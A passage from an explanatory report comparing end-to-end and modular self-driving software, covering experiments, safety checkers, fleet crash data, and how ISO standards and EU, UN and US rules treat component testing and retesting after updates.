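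*PerceptDrive* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It blocked the training signal at one internal connection, so errors in the path could no longer adjust earlier stages. This version scored 85.8 on NAVSIM, while a version that lacked a different training step scored 90.0. The gap suggests that letting the signal through helps, but NAVSIM is not a true closed-loop test, and blocking one connection is not the same as developing two components separately.

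A modular system did better than an end-to-end network in an older experiment, *Learning a Decision Module by Imitating Driver's Control Behaviors* (2019). The modular system, which had a learned decision component, drove through a simulated town without a collision, while the end-to-end network crossed a lane line at a narrow bend. The modular system also needed 15 hours of training instead of 31. However, the town had no other road users to detect or predict.

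A separately trained perception network can also help train end-to-end models. In *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026) used a conventional image-labelling network to train six end-to-end models to suppress sky, plants and buildings, then removed that network before driving. All six models improved, by 0.3 to 1.0 points on a test that includes recovery from a wrong position. Hiding the background from a finished model had not helped, because the model had already mixed background information into its representation of the rest of the image. This mixing also makes it hard for engineers to trace a bad decision to one part of an image.

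These experiments support training perception in a way that takes the driving task into account. They do not show that training everything jointly leads to fewer crashes than training good components separately, and none measured failures on public roads.

### What a team gives up

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks end-to-end learning makes it much easier to get the first 90 percent of driving to work. In Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, he calls it seductive for companies but dangerous for safety. Engineers need a place mid-system to "wiretap" the process, and a learned message doesn't provide one by default. Bosch's Mathias Pillin defends a design with separate perception, fusion and planning blocks whose interfaces adapt during joint training. When an audience member asked him how readable those interfaces were, Yoshida heard no good answer.

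Kendall considers the objection out of date, because engineers now have good tools for studying networks. Kendall also thinks it naive to expect to trace each outcome of a complex intelligent machine to a single line of code. That may be true, but a team can benefit from an object list without so complete an explanation. It needs to find out, before the car drives, how often the software misses a pedestrian.

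Learning from final actions alone may also take far more data. Shalev-Shwartz (2016) proved in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* that the number of examples needed grows exponentially in some cases. For example, suppose the right action depends on ten yes-or-no facts. A learner given labels for each fact might need only a few examples of each answer, while one given labels only for the action may have to see many of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. The proof concerns specially constructed cases, and Tesla can collect rare events from a very large fleet, so the result does not prove that the approach fails.

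Retraining is the bigger obstacle to limiting tests after an update. The same weights affect many decisions, so a change that makes the car stop for floodwater can also alter how it approaches a junction. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives a small example. When five driving models adjusted themselves to noisy camera images, all five improved their overall closed-loop scores on ten routes. But a separate analysis of path errors showed worse results in some situations after the adjustment, which a team looking only at the average would miss.

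Developers can limit how much of an end-to-end system changes by retraining only one part. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a complete driver on simplified simulated images, froze its planner, and retrained only perception so that real images produced the same internal values. Those values then serve as a fixed interface between perception and planner, even though they have no labels. The new perception stage matches the old one on the training images, but nothing guarantees a match on an unusual street.

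Tesla responds by retesting the whole driving system, mostly in simulation. Elluswamy shows a year-old case in which the car passed too close to a pedestrian. In a simulated rerun, the newer network moves aside as soon as the pedestrian emerges. Tesla can also alter a recording so that another vehicle cuts across the car's path. This is a sensible way to keep old failures from returning, but every update requires testing the whole system again, which advocates of separate validation want to avoid.

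### The mixed designs of late 2026

Most large developers now combine joint training with some readable structure. Waymo once relied on many specialised models, which its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls "modular spaghetti". Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) instead describes three large parts. The first quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data. The second, a model trained on images and text, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. The third uses their outputs to predict other road users' behaviour and generate the car's path.

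The parts of Waymo's system exchange learned numbers, and the training signal passes through all of them. They also produce explicit objects and road features. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, this lets Waymo's engineers test parts independently, for example by checking whether the first part lists every object in a scene. This is an advantage over a network without such a list. But the path generator also uses the learned numbers, so a perfect object list is only partial evidence that the generator received good input.

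General Motors (GM) calls its design "compound AI". Agarwal explains that GM's path generator receives both readable tracks and learned numbers, and that errors in the path adjust the shared perception network. Mobileye uses the same phrase for something closer to the layered design, which separates perception, decision-making and planning. Mobileye's *Autonomous Decisions* points out that ChatGPT answers a multiplication question by writing a short program and running it, so even a learned system relies on separate parts with defined interfaces.

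Nvidia pairs a learned driver with a conventional driving stack that checks it. Waymo and GM also check the proposed path before the car follows it. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). He gave no failure rates. Axios notes that the standards Waymo promotes also favour a company with Waymo's head start.

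Kendall, Wayve's CEO, thinks that combining rules with learning often combines the weaknesses of both, or just adds cost and complexity. Yet Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram of its software. Its function is unclear, but the practical difference between the companies may be smaller than their marketing suggests.

### A safety checker needs an interface too

A checker needs a path in an agreed format, and road information that is recent and accurate enough to check the path against. Engineers also have to decide what the car does when the checker rejects a path. Having removed the connection between perception and planning, they therefore add one between the planner and the checker, although it is much narrower and easier to test.

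Within those limits, a checker can prevent many crashes. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted openpilot, the driver-assistance software, to closed-loop driving and kept a limit, outside the learned driver, that responds to the vehicle ahead. Without this limit, at-fault front collisions rose from 15 to 76 in a test of 433 scenes. The comparison somewhat overstates the limit's benefit, because training gave the learned driver no target for braking. One that had learned to brake well would probably have depended on the limit less.

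The checker's source of information limits which failures it can detect. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a learned monitor that predicts collisions from UniAD's internal data. In one scene, UniAD detected a road user approaching from the side but still planned to drive straight on, and the monitor correctly predicted a crash. In another, UniAD failed to detect a bus in front of the car, so the bus was also missing from the monitor's input, and the monitor predicted no collision.

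This could matter for commercial systems. Waymo calls its checker independent, but wrote in 2025 that the main model's objects and road features support safety validation, and that the path generator also produces signals for that validation. GM's guardrails can likewise use the tracks and map that the shared network produces. A checker that relied only on these outputs would catch a path through a detected pedestrian but accept a path through an undetected one. A separate detector would help if it did not miss the same pedestrians.

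The remaining faults fall into groups that call for different remedies:

| Fault | Can a checker catch it? |
|---|---|
| The path runs through an object in the checker's input | Yes, if it receives the path early enough |
| The path demands more grip or steering than the car has | Yes, if its model of the car and road is right |
| Perception and the checker both miss an object | No |
| The car breaks a rule that engineers gave the checker | Yes, if it recognises that the rule applies |
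| Nobody foresaw the situation | Only if the path also breaks a general rule |
| The path is safe when the checker approves it, but a pedestrian then steps out | Only if a later check still leaves room to stop |

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in 2026, although the company's checker is supposed to compare paths with traffic law. The public reports do not show whether the checker failed to recognise the closures, lacked a suitable rule, or approved the path to avoid another hazard.

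Rejecting a path is also easier than finding a better one. If a pedestrian is 10 metres ahead of a car driving at 50 km/h, even full braking leads to a collision, so the checker would have needed to reject the path earlier. Nvidia's arrangement has an advantage here if the conventional stack can supply its own path. But that stack would then take over mainly in situations that the learned driver handles badly, which may be hard for both, so its average performance in ordinary traffic would be a poor guide to its performance after a handover.

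Changing a setting can also make the system perform worse, even when the trained model stays the same. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning*, the software selected a speed from those that its scores classed as safe. When it chose the fastest instead of the middle one, the share of successful routes fell from 49.1 to 40.5 percent. A checker can also create a loop like the one that stopped the van Alice, if each rejection slows the car and prompts another path that the checker rejects. After retraining the planner, a team should therefore test it together with the checker, even if the checker's code has not changed.

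### Why fleet records cannot settle the question

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). This is strong evidence that a car with a mixed design can drive more safely than people do on the same kinds of roads, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from the software's design.

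Waymo's cars carry lidar, radar and cameras, use detailed maps, and operate in areas the company has prepared. Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras. When Tesla launched its service in Austin in June 2025, a safety operator sat in the passenger seat and remote staff could watch the cars. If one fleet crashed less than the other, the reason could be differences in sensors, streets, weather or human supervision.

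Supervision can even reverse a comparison between fleets. If software would crash once in 100,000 miles on its own, and a supervisor prevents 99 of every 100 crashes, the supervised fleet crashes once in 10 million miles. A driverless fleet that crashes once in a million miles would then have ten times the crash rate, even though its software would crash only a tenth as often without supervision.

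Waymo's total also covers more than one generation of software, because the company gradually replaced its specialised models with larger ones. Koopman argues that a robotaxi rebuilt around end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle", and that it would be very suspect to claim the old safety data still applies. By that standard, even Waymo's record would have to be divided by software version before anyone could learn much from it about architecture.

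A fair trial would put separately and jointly trained software in identical cars, with the same sensors, maps and supervision, and assign the cars to routes at random. Crashes are rare enough to make this slow. If one version had 20 percent fewer crashes per mile, and both drove the same distance, the number of crashes needed in the worse group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would be about

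$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (1 + 0.8)}{(1 - 0.8)^2} \approx 353,$$

with about 282 in the other. The two numbers in the first bracket set the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and the 80 percent chance of success. Both versions would also have to stay unchanged throughout the trial, while a company that finds a dangerous fault has to repair it at once.

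## Do standards and regulators accept approval of single components?

Developers update driving software often, and standards and laws partly determine how much of the car they must retest each time. The main standards allow tests of single components as evidence but require the final judgement to be made on the complete vehicle. The European Union's approval rules do the same.

### What ISO 26262 allows for a single component

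ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a component "out of context", without knowing which car will use it. The supplier writes down assumptions about the car and develops the component to suit them. For example, a supplier of prediction software might assume that the tracks the software receives are at most 100 milliseconds old and that the car drives no faster than 60 km/h. The supplier can then offer the same software and test results to several carmakers.

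Each carmaker has to check these assumptions against its own car. If the car drives at 80 km/h, the carmaker has to limit its speed or have the component adapted and tested again. Such a check could have saved Ariane 5, but only if somebody had recorded what trajectory the old unit was designed for.

The standard also lets engineers split a safety requirement between components. It grades requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, and D demands the most rigorous development. Engineers choose the level by considering how badly a failure of the car could hurt people, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily people could still avoid harm. They can split a level D requirement in three ways:

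- one component at level C and one at level A
- two components at level B
- one component at level D and one with ordinary quality management.

Suppose the requirement to brake for pedestrians has level D. One team could build a camera channel and another a radar-lidar channel, each to level B. Each channel must be able to meet the original requirement by itself, and engineers must look for anything that could make both fail. They still have to integrate the two channels and test them together at level D.

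The integrity levels in ISO 26262 describe how carefully engineers work, not how likely a component is to fail, so splitting a requirement between two channels does not involve multiplying their miss rates. The split still depends on the channels being independent. Even channels that satisfy the rules for a split can both fail to detect the same pedestrian in fog, because ISO 26262 leaves such functional insufficiencies to ISO 21448.

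Final safety validation takes place at the vehicle level. ISO 26262 recommends tests with users under real-life conditions only at that level.

### Component evidence in the newer standards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, accepts component tests as part of the evidence about known scenarios, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk. Developers must also evaluate the risk from scenarios that nobody has identified yet. Component tests designed around known conditions contribute less to that evaluation, and the standard's suggested methods for it include long drives with complete vehicles.

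UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A supplier can write a safety case for a component without reference to a particular car. The carmaker can then use it in the car's safety case if the supplier's assumptions hold for that car. This makes component evidence easier to reuse, but the carmaker still has to argue that the complete car is safe.

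ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the safety of automated driving as a whole. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specification builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety documents and validation steps.

The same paper, which has a co-author from Wayve, divides the safety case for an end-to-end design into phases for setting requirements, testing, and monitoring after release. A safety case can therefore have separate parts even if the software does not. But a carmaker cannot install one of those parts in another car the way it could install a detector.

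ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, is the most relevant document for a trained detector or predictor. Nolte and colleagues point out that developers following it should already have analysed the safety of the whole system when they start on the AI component. The document does not explain how to connect that analysis to the analysis of the component. A team can therefore follow the standard and still not know what limit on displacement error, if any, would make its car safe.

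### What the European Union approves

Manufacturers need approval before they can put a fully automated vehicle on the EU market. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), that approval applies to a type of vehicle with regard to its automated driving system. Vehicles are of different types if they differ in features that significantly influence the system's performance. The same software in a heavier van with different brakes might therefore need another approval.

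The manufacturer's documents must list every unit, explain what it does and show which signals connect it to the others. The authority can consider results from test benches, and it checks how the system reacts when testers simulate a fault in a single unit.

Tests of the vehicle are still compulsory. Approval cannot rest on computer simulation alone, and the authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests on a track and on the road. It may leave out only tests that do not apply to the vehicle's operating conditions. In one test, a dummy pedestrian crosses the lane at 5 km/h. If nothing hides the pedestrian, the car must avoid a collision when travelling at any speed up to 60 km/h.

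An authority therefore cannot approve a new ADS under these rules on component evidence alone. Countries outside the EU have their own rules, and an authority there may have approved one on that basis.

Even the compulsory tests cannot show that fatal crashes are rare enough. The regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers may justify a different measure. By the $3/r$ rule, a direct demonstration would take 30 million hours without a death. The EU's original scheme allowed only 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type per year. If 1,500 cars each drove 20 hours a day, they would need

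$$\frac{30{,}000{,}000}{1{,}500 \times 20} = 1{,}000 \text{ days.}$$

The authority therefore also audits how the manufacturer manages safety, and the manufacturer must report safety data once the cars are in use. IAMTS and CITA's *Assuring Regulatory Compliance of Connected and Automated Vehicles during their Operational Lifetime* (2023) likewise says that valid statistical proof is impossible before launch. It recommends more inspections during a car's life, a service many members of the two organisations provide.

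*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 to prepare for unlimited numbers of cars that park themselves. Such a car may rely on sensors in the car park, possibly supplied by another company, but the manufacturer remains solely responsible for meeting the parking requirements. The new tests use the complete car. In one, the car must stop for an object placed behind a curve on a ramp.

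### The UN rules and the American system

The 1958 UN agreement on vehicle regulations allows authorities to approve single parts, such as headlamps and tyres, as well as whole vehicles. Testers can measure a headlamp's beam on a bench and compare it with limits that apply to any car. A separate regulation covers how manufacturers install lamps on the vehicle. No one has established comparable limits for a predictor, and how much a predictor's errors matter depends on the planner.

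The new UN Regulation 185 covers the approval of "motor vehicles with regard to their Automated Driving Systems". The responsible UN forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). As of early December 2026, it is not yet in force, although UN News (2026) had expected it to be about a month after adoption. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the participating countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

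A parallel Global Technical Regulation is meant for countries that do not approve vehicles before sale, including the United States. The proposal would require manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and in real traffic, and to write a safety case for the entire driving task, according to a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A Japanese official who helped lead the work explained that both sets of rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on fixed pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Manufacturers may therefore have some freedom in how they use component evidence, but that evidence has to support a claim about the whole driving task.

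The expert group that drafted the UN rules still has work to do. In May 2026, the UN working party that oversees it sought to extend the group's mandate by three years (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale, but it can investigate defects and order recalls. NHTSA (2026) asked in January for comments on the draft UN rules, partly to inform possible American action on the safety and performance of automated driving.

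A company can therefore install a new predictor after testing only that component, without asking NHTSA first. Some states add conditions, and California requires permits for driverless cars. Federal law lets the company choose its tests but doesn't treat a component test as proof of safety. If the update makes cars pass stopped school buses, as one of Waymo's updates did, the company has to recall the cars, however well the predictor performed when tested alone.

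### What to test again after replacing the predictor

Suppose a robotaxi company replaces its prediction component and changes nothing else. The new predictor uses the same message format and has a lower displacement error on recorded drives. The company could repeat all its tests, analyse which parts of the car the change could affect and test those, or rely on modular safety approval:

| Test | Full retesting | Change-impact analysis | Modular safety approval |
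|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on recorded images | Repeat | Skip | Skip |
| Predictor on recorded tracks | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Predictor's computing time | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Planner with the new predictions | Repeat | Repeat | Skip |
| Wheel control on a track | Repeat | Repeat if the planner requests new kinds of manoeuvre | Skip |
| Complete car in traffic | Repeat | Repeat where the change could matter | Skip |

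With full retesting, the company doesn't have to guess what the new predictor might affect. But retesting only repeats existing tests, so if none of them includes a school bus, it won't reveal a problem with school buses. The company also can't drive 30 million hours after each update, so even full retesting depends on older evidence about rare crashes.

**Change-impact analysis** starts by listing everything that uses the predictor's output. The planner uses it directly, and a function that clears the way for buses might too. The wheel controller receives only a trajectory. If the new trajectories stay within the range of speeds, accelerations and yaw accelerations already tested, the company can reasonably skip the controller's track tests.

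The difficult part is deciding where the effects end. A different prediction can make the car stop in a different place, where a parked van blocks its view. The detector then receives images it would not have received before, even though its code is the same. Following every possible effect would require testing the whole car.

The company can reduce this problem by running the old and new software on the same recorded encounters and looking for differences in what the car would do. Let $q$ be the share of encounters in which the car would act differently, and $f$ the share of those that end in a failure with the new software. The other encounters end as they did before, so

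$$p_{\text{new}} \leq p_{\text{old}} + q f$$

where $p$ is the probability of a failure per encounter. Suppose the car would act differently in 1 percent of encounters, and the company wants the update to add at most one failure per million. Then $f$ can be at most 1 in 10,000. By the $3/r$ rule, the company needs about 30,000 of the changed encounters without a failure, whereas showing a rate of one in a million from scratch would take 3 million encounters.

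The company still needs about 3 million recorded encounters to find those 30,000, but a large fleet may already have them. It also needs a realistic simulator for the changed encounters. Ten updates that are each allowed to add one failure per million could together add ten per million, so the company still has to measure the failure rate of the complete car from time to time.

This comparison uses the predictor and planner together, so it is not a component test. But it lets the company keep much of the value of its earlier driving, a large part of what advocates want from separate validation.

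**Modular safety approval** would save the most work. The company would test the new predictor against its contract and rely on the existing approvals for everything else. This is safe only if the other components work with any prediction that the contract allows. Prediction is a hard place to start, because a predictor with lower displacement error does not reliably make a car drive better. A wheel controller would be a more promising start, since engineers can measure how closely a car follows a given trajectory.

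The EU's rules are closest to change-impact analysis. For software updates, they rely on UN Regulation 156, which requires manufacturers to have a process for identifying what else depends on the updated system and whether the update affects an approved system. If the manufacturer seeks a new approval to distinguish software versions, the European Commission wants the parties to avoid repeating tests where possible. The rule for sensor changes is stricter. The manufacturer must report any change to a sensing component or its installation options, and the authority must assess it again.
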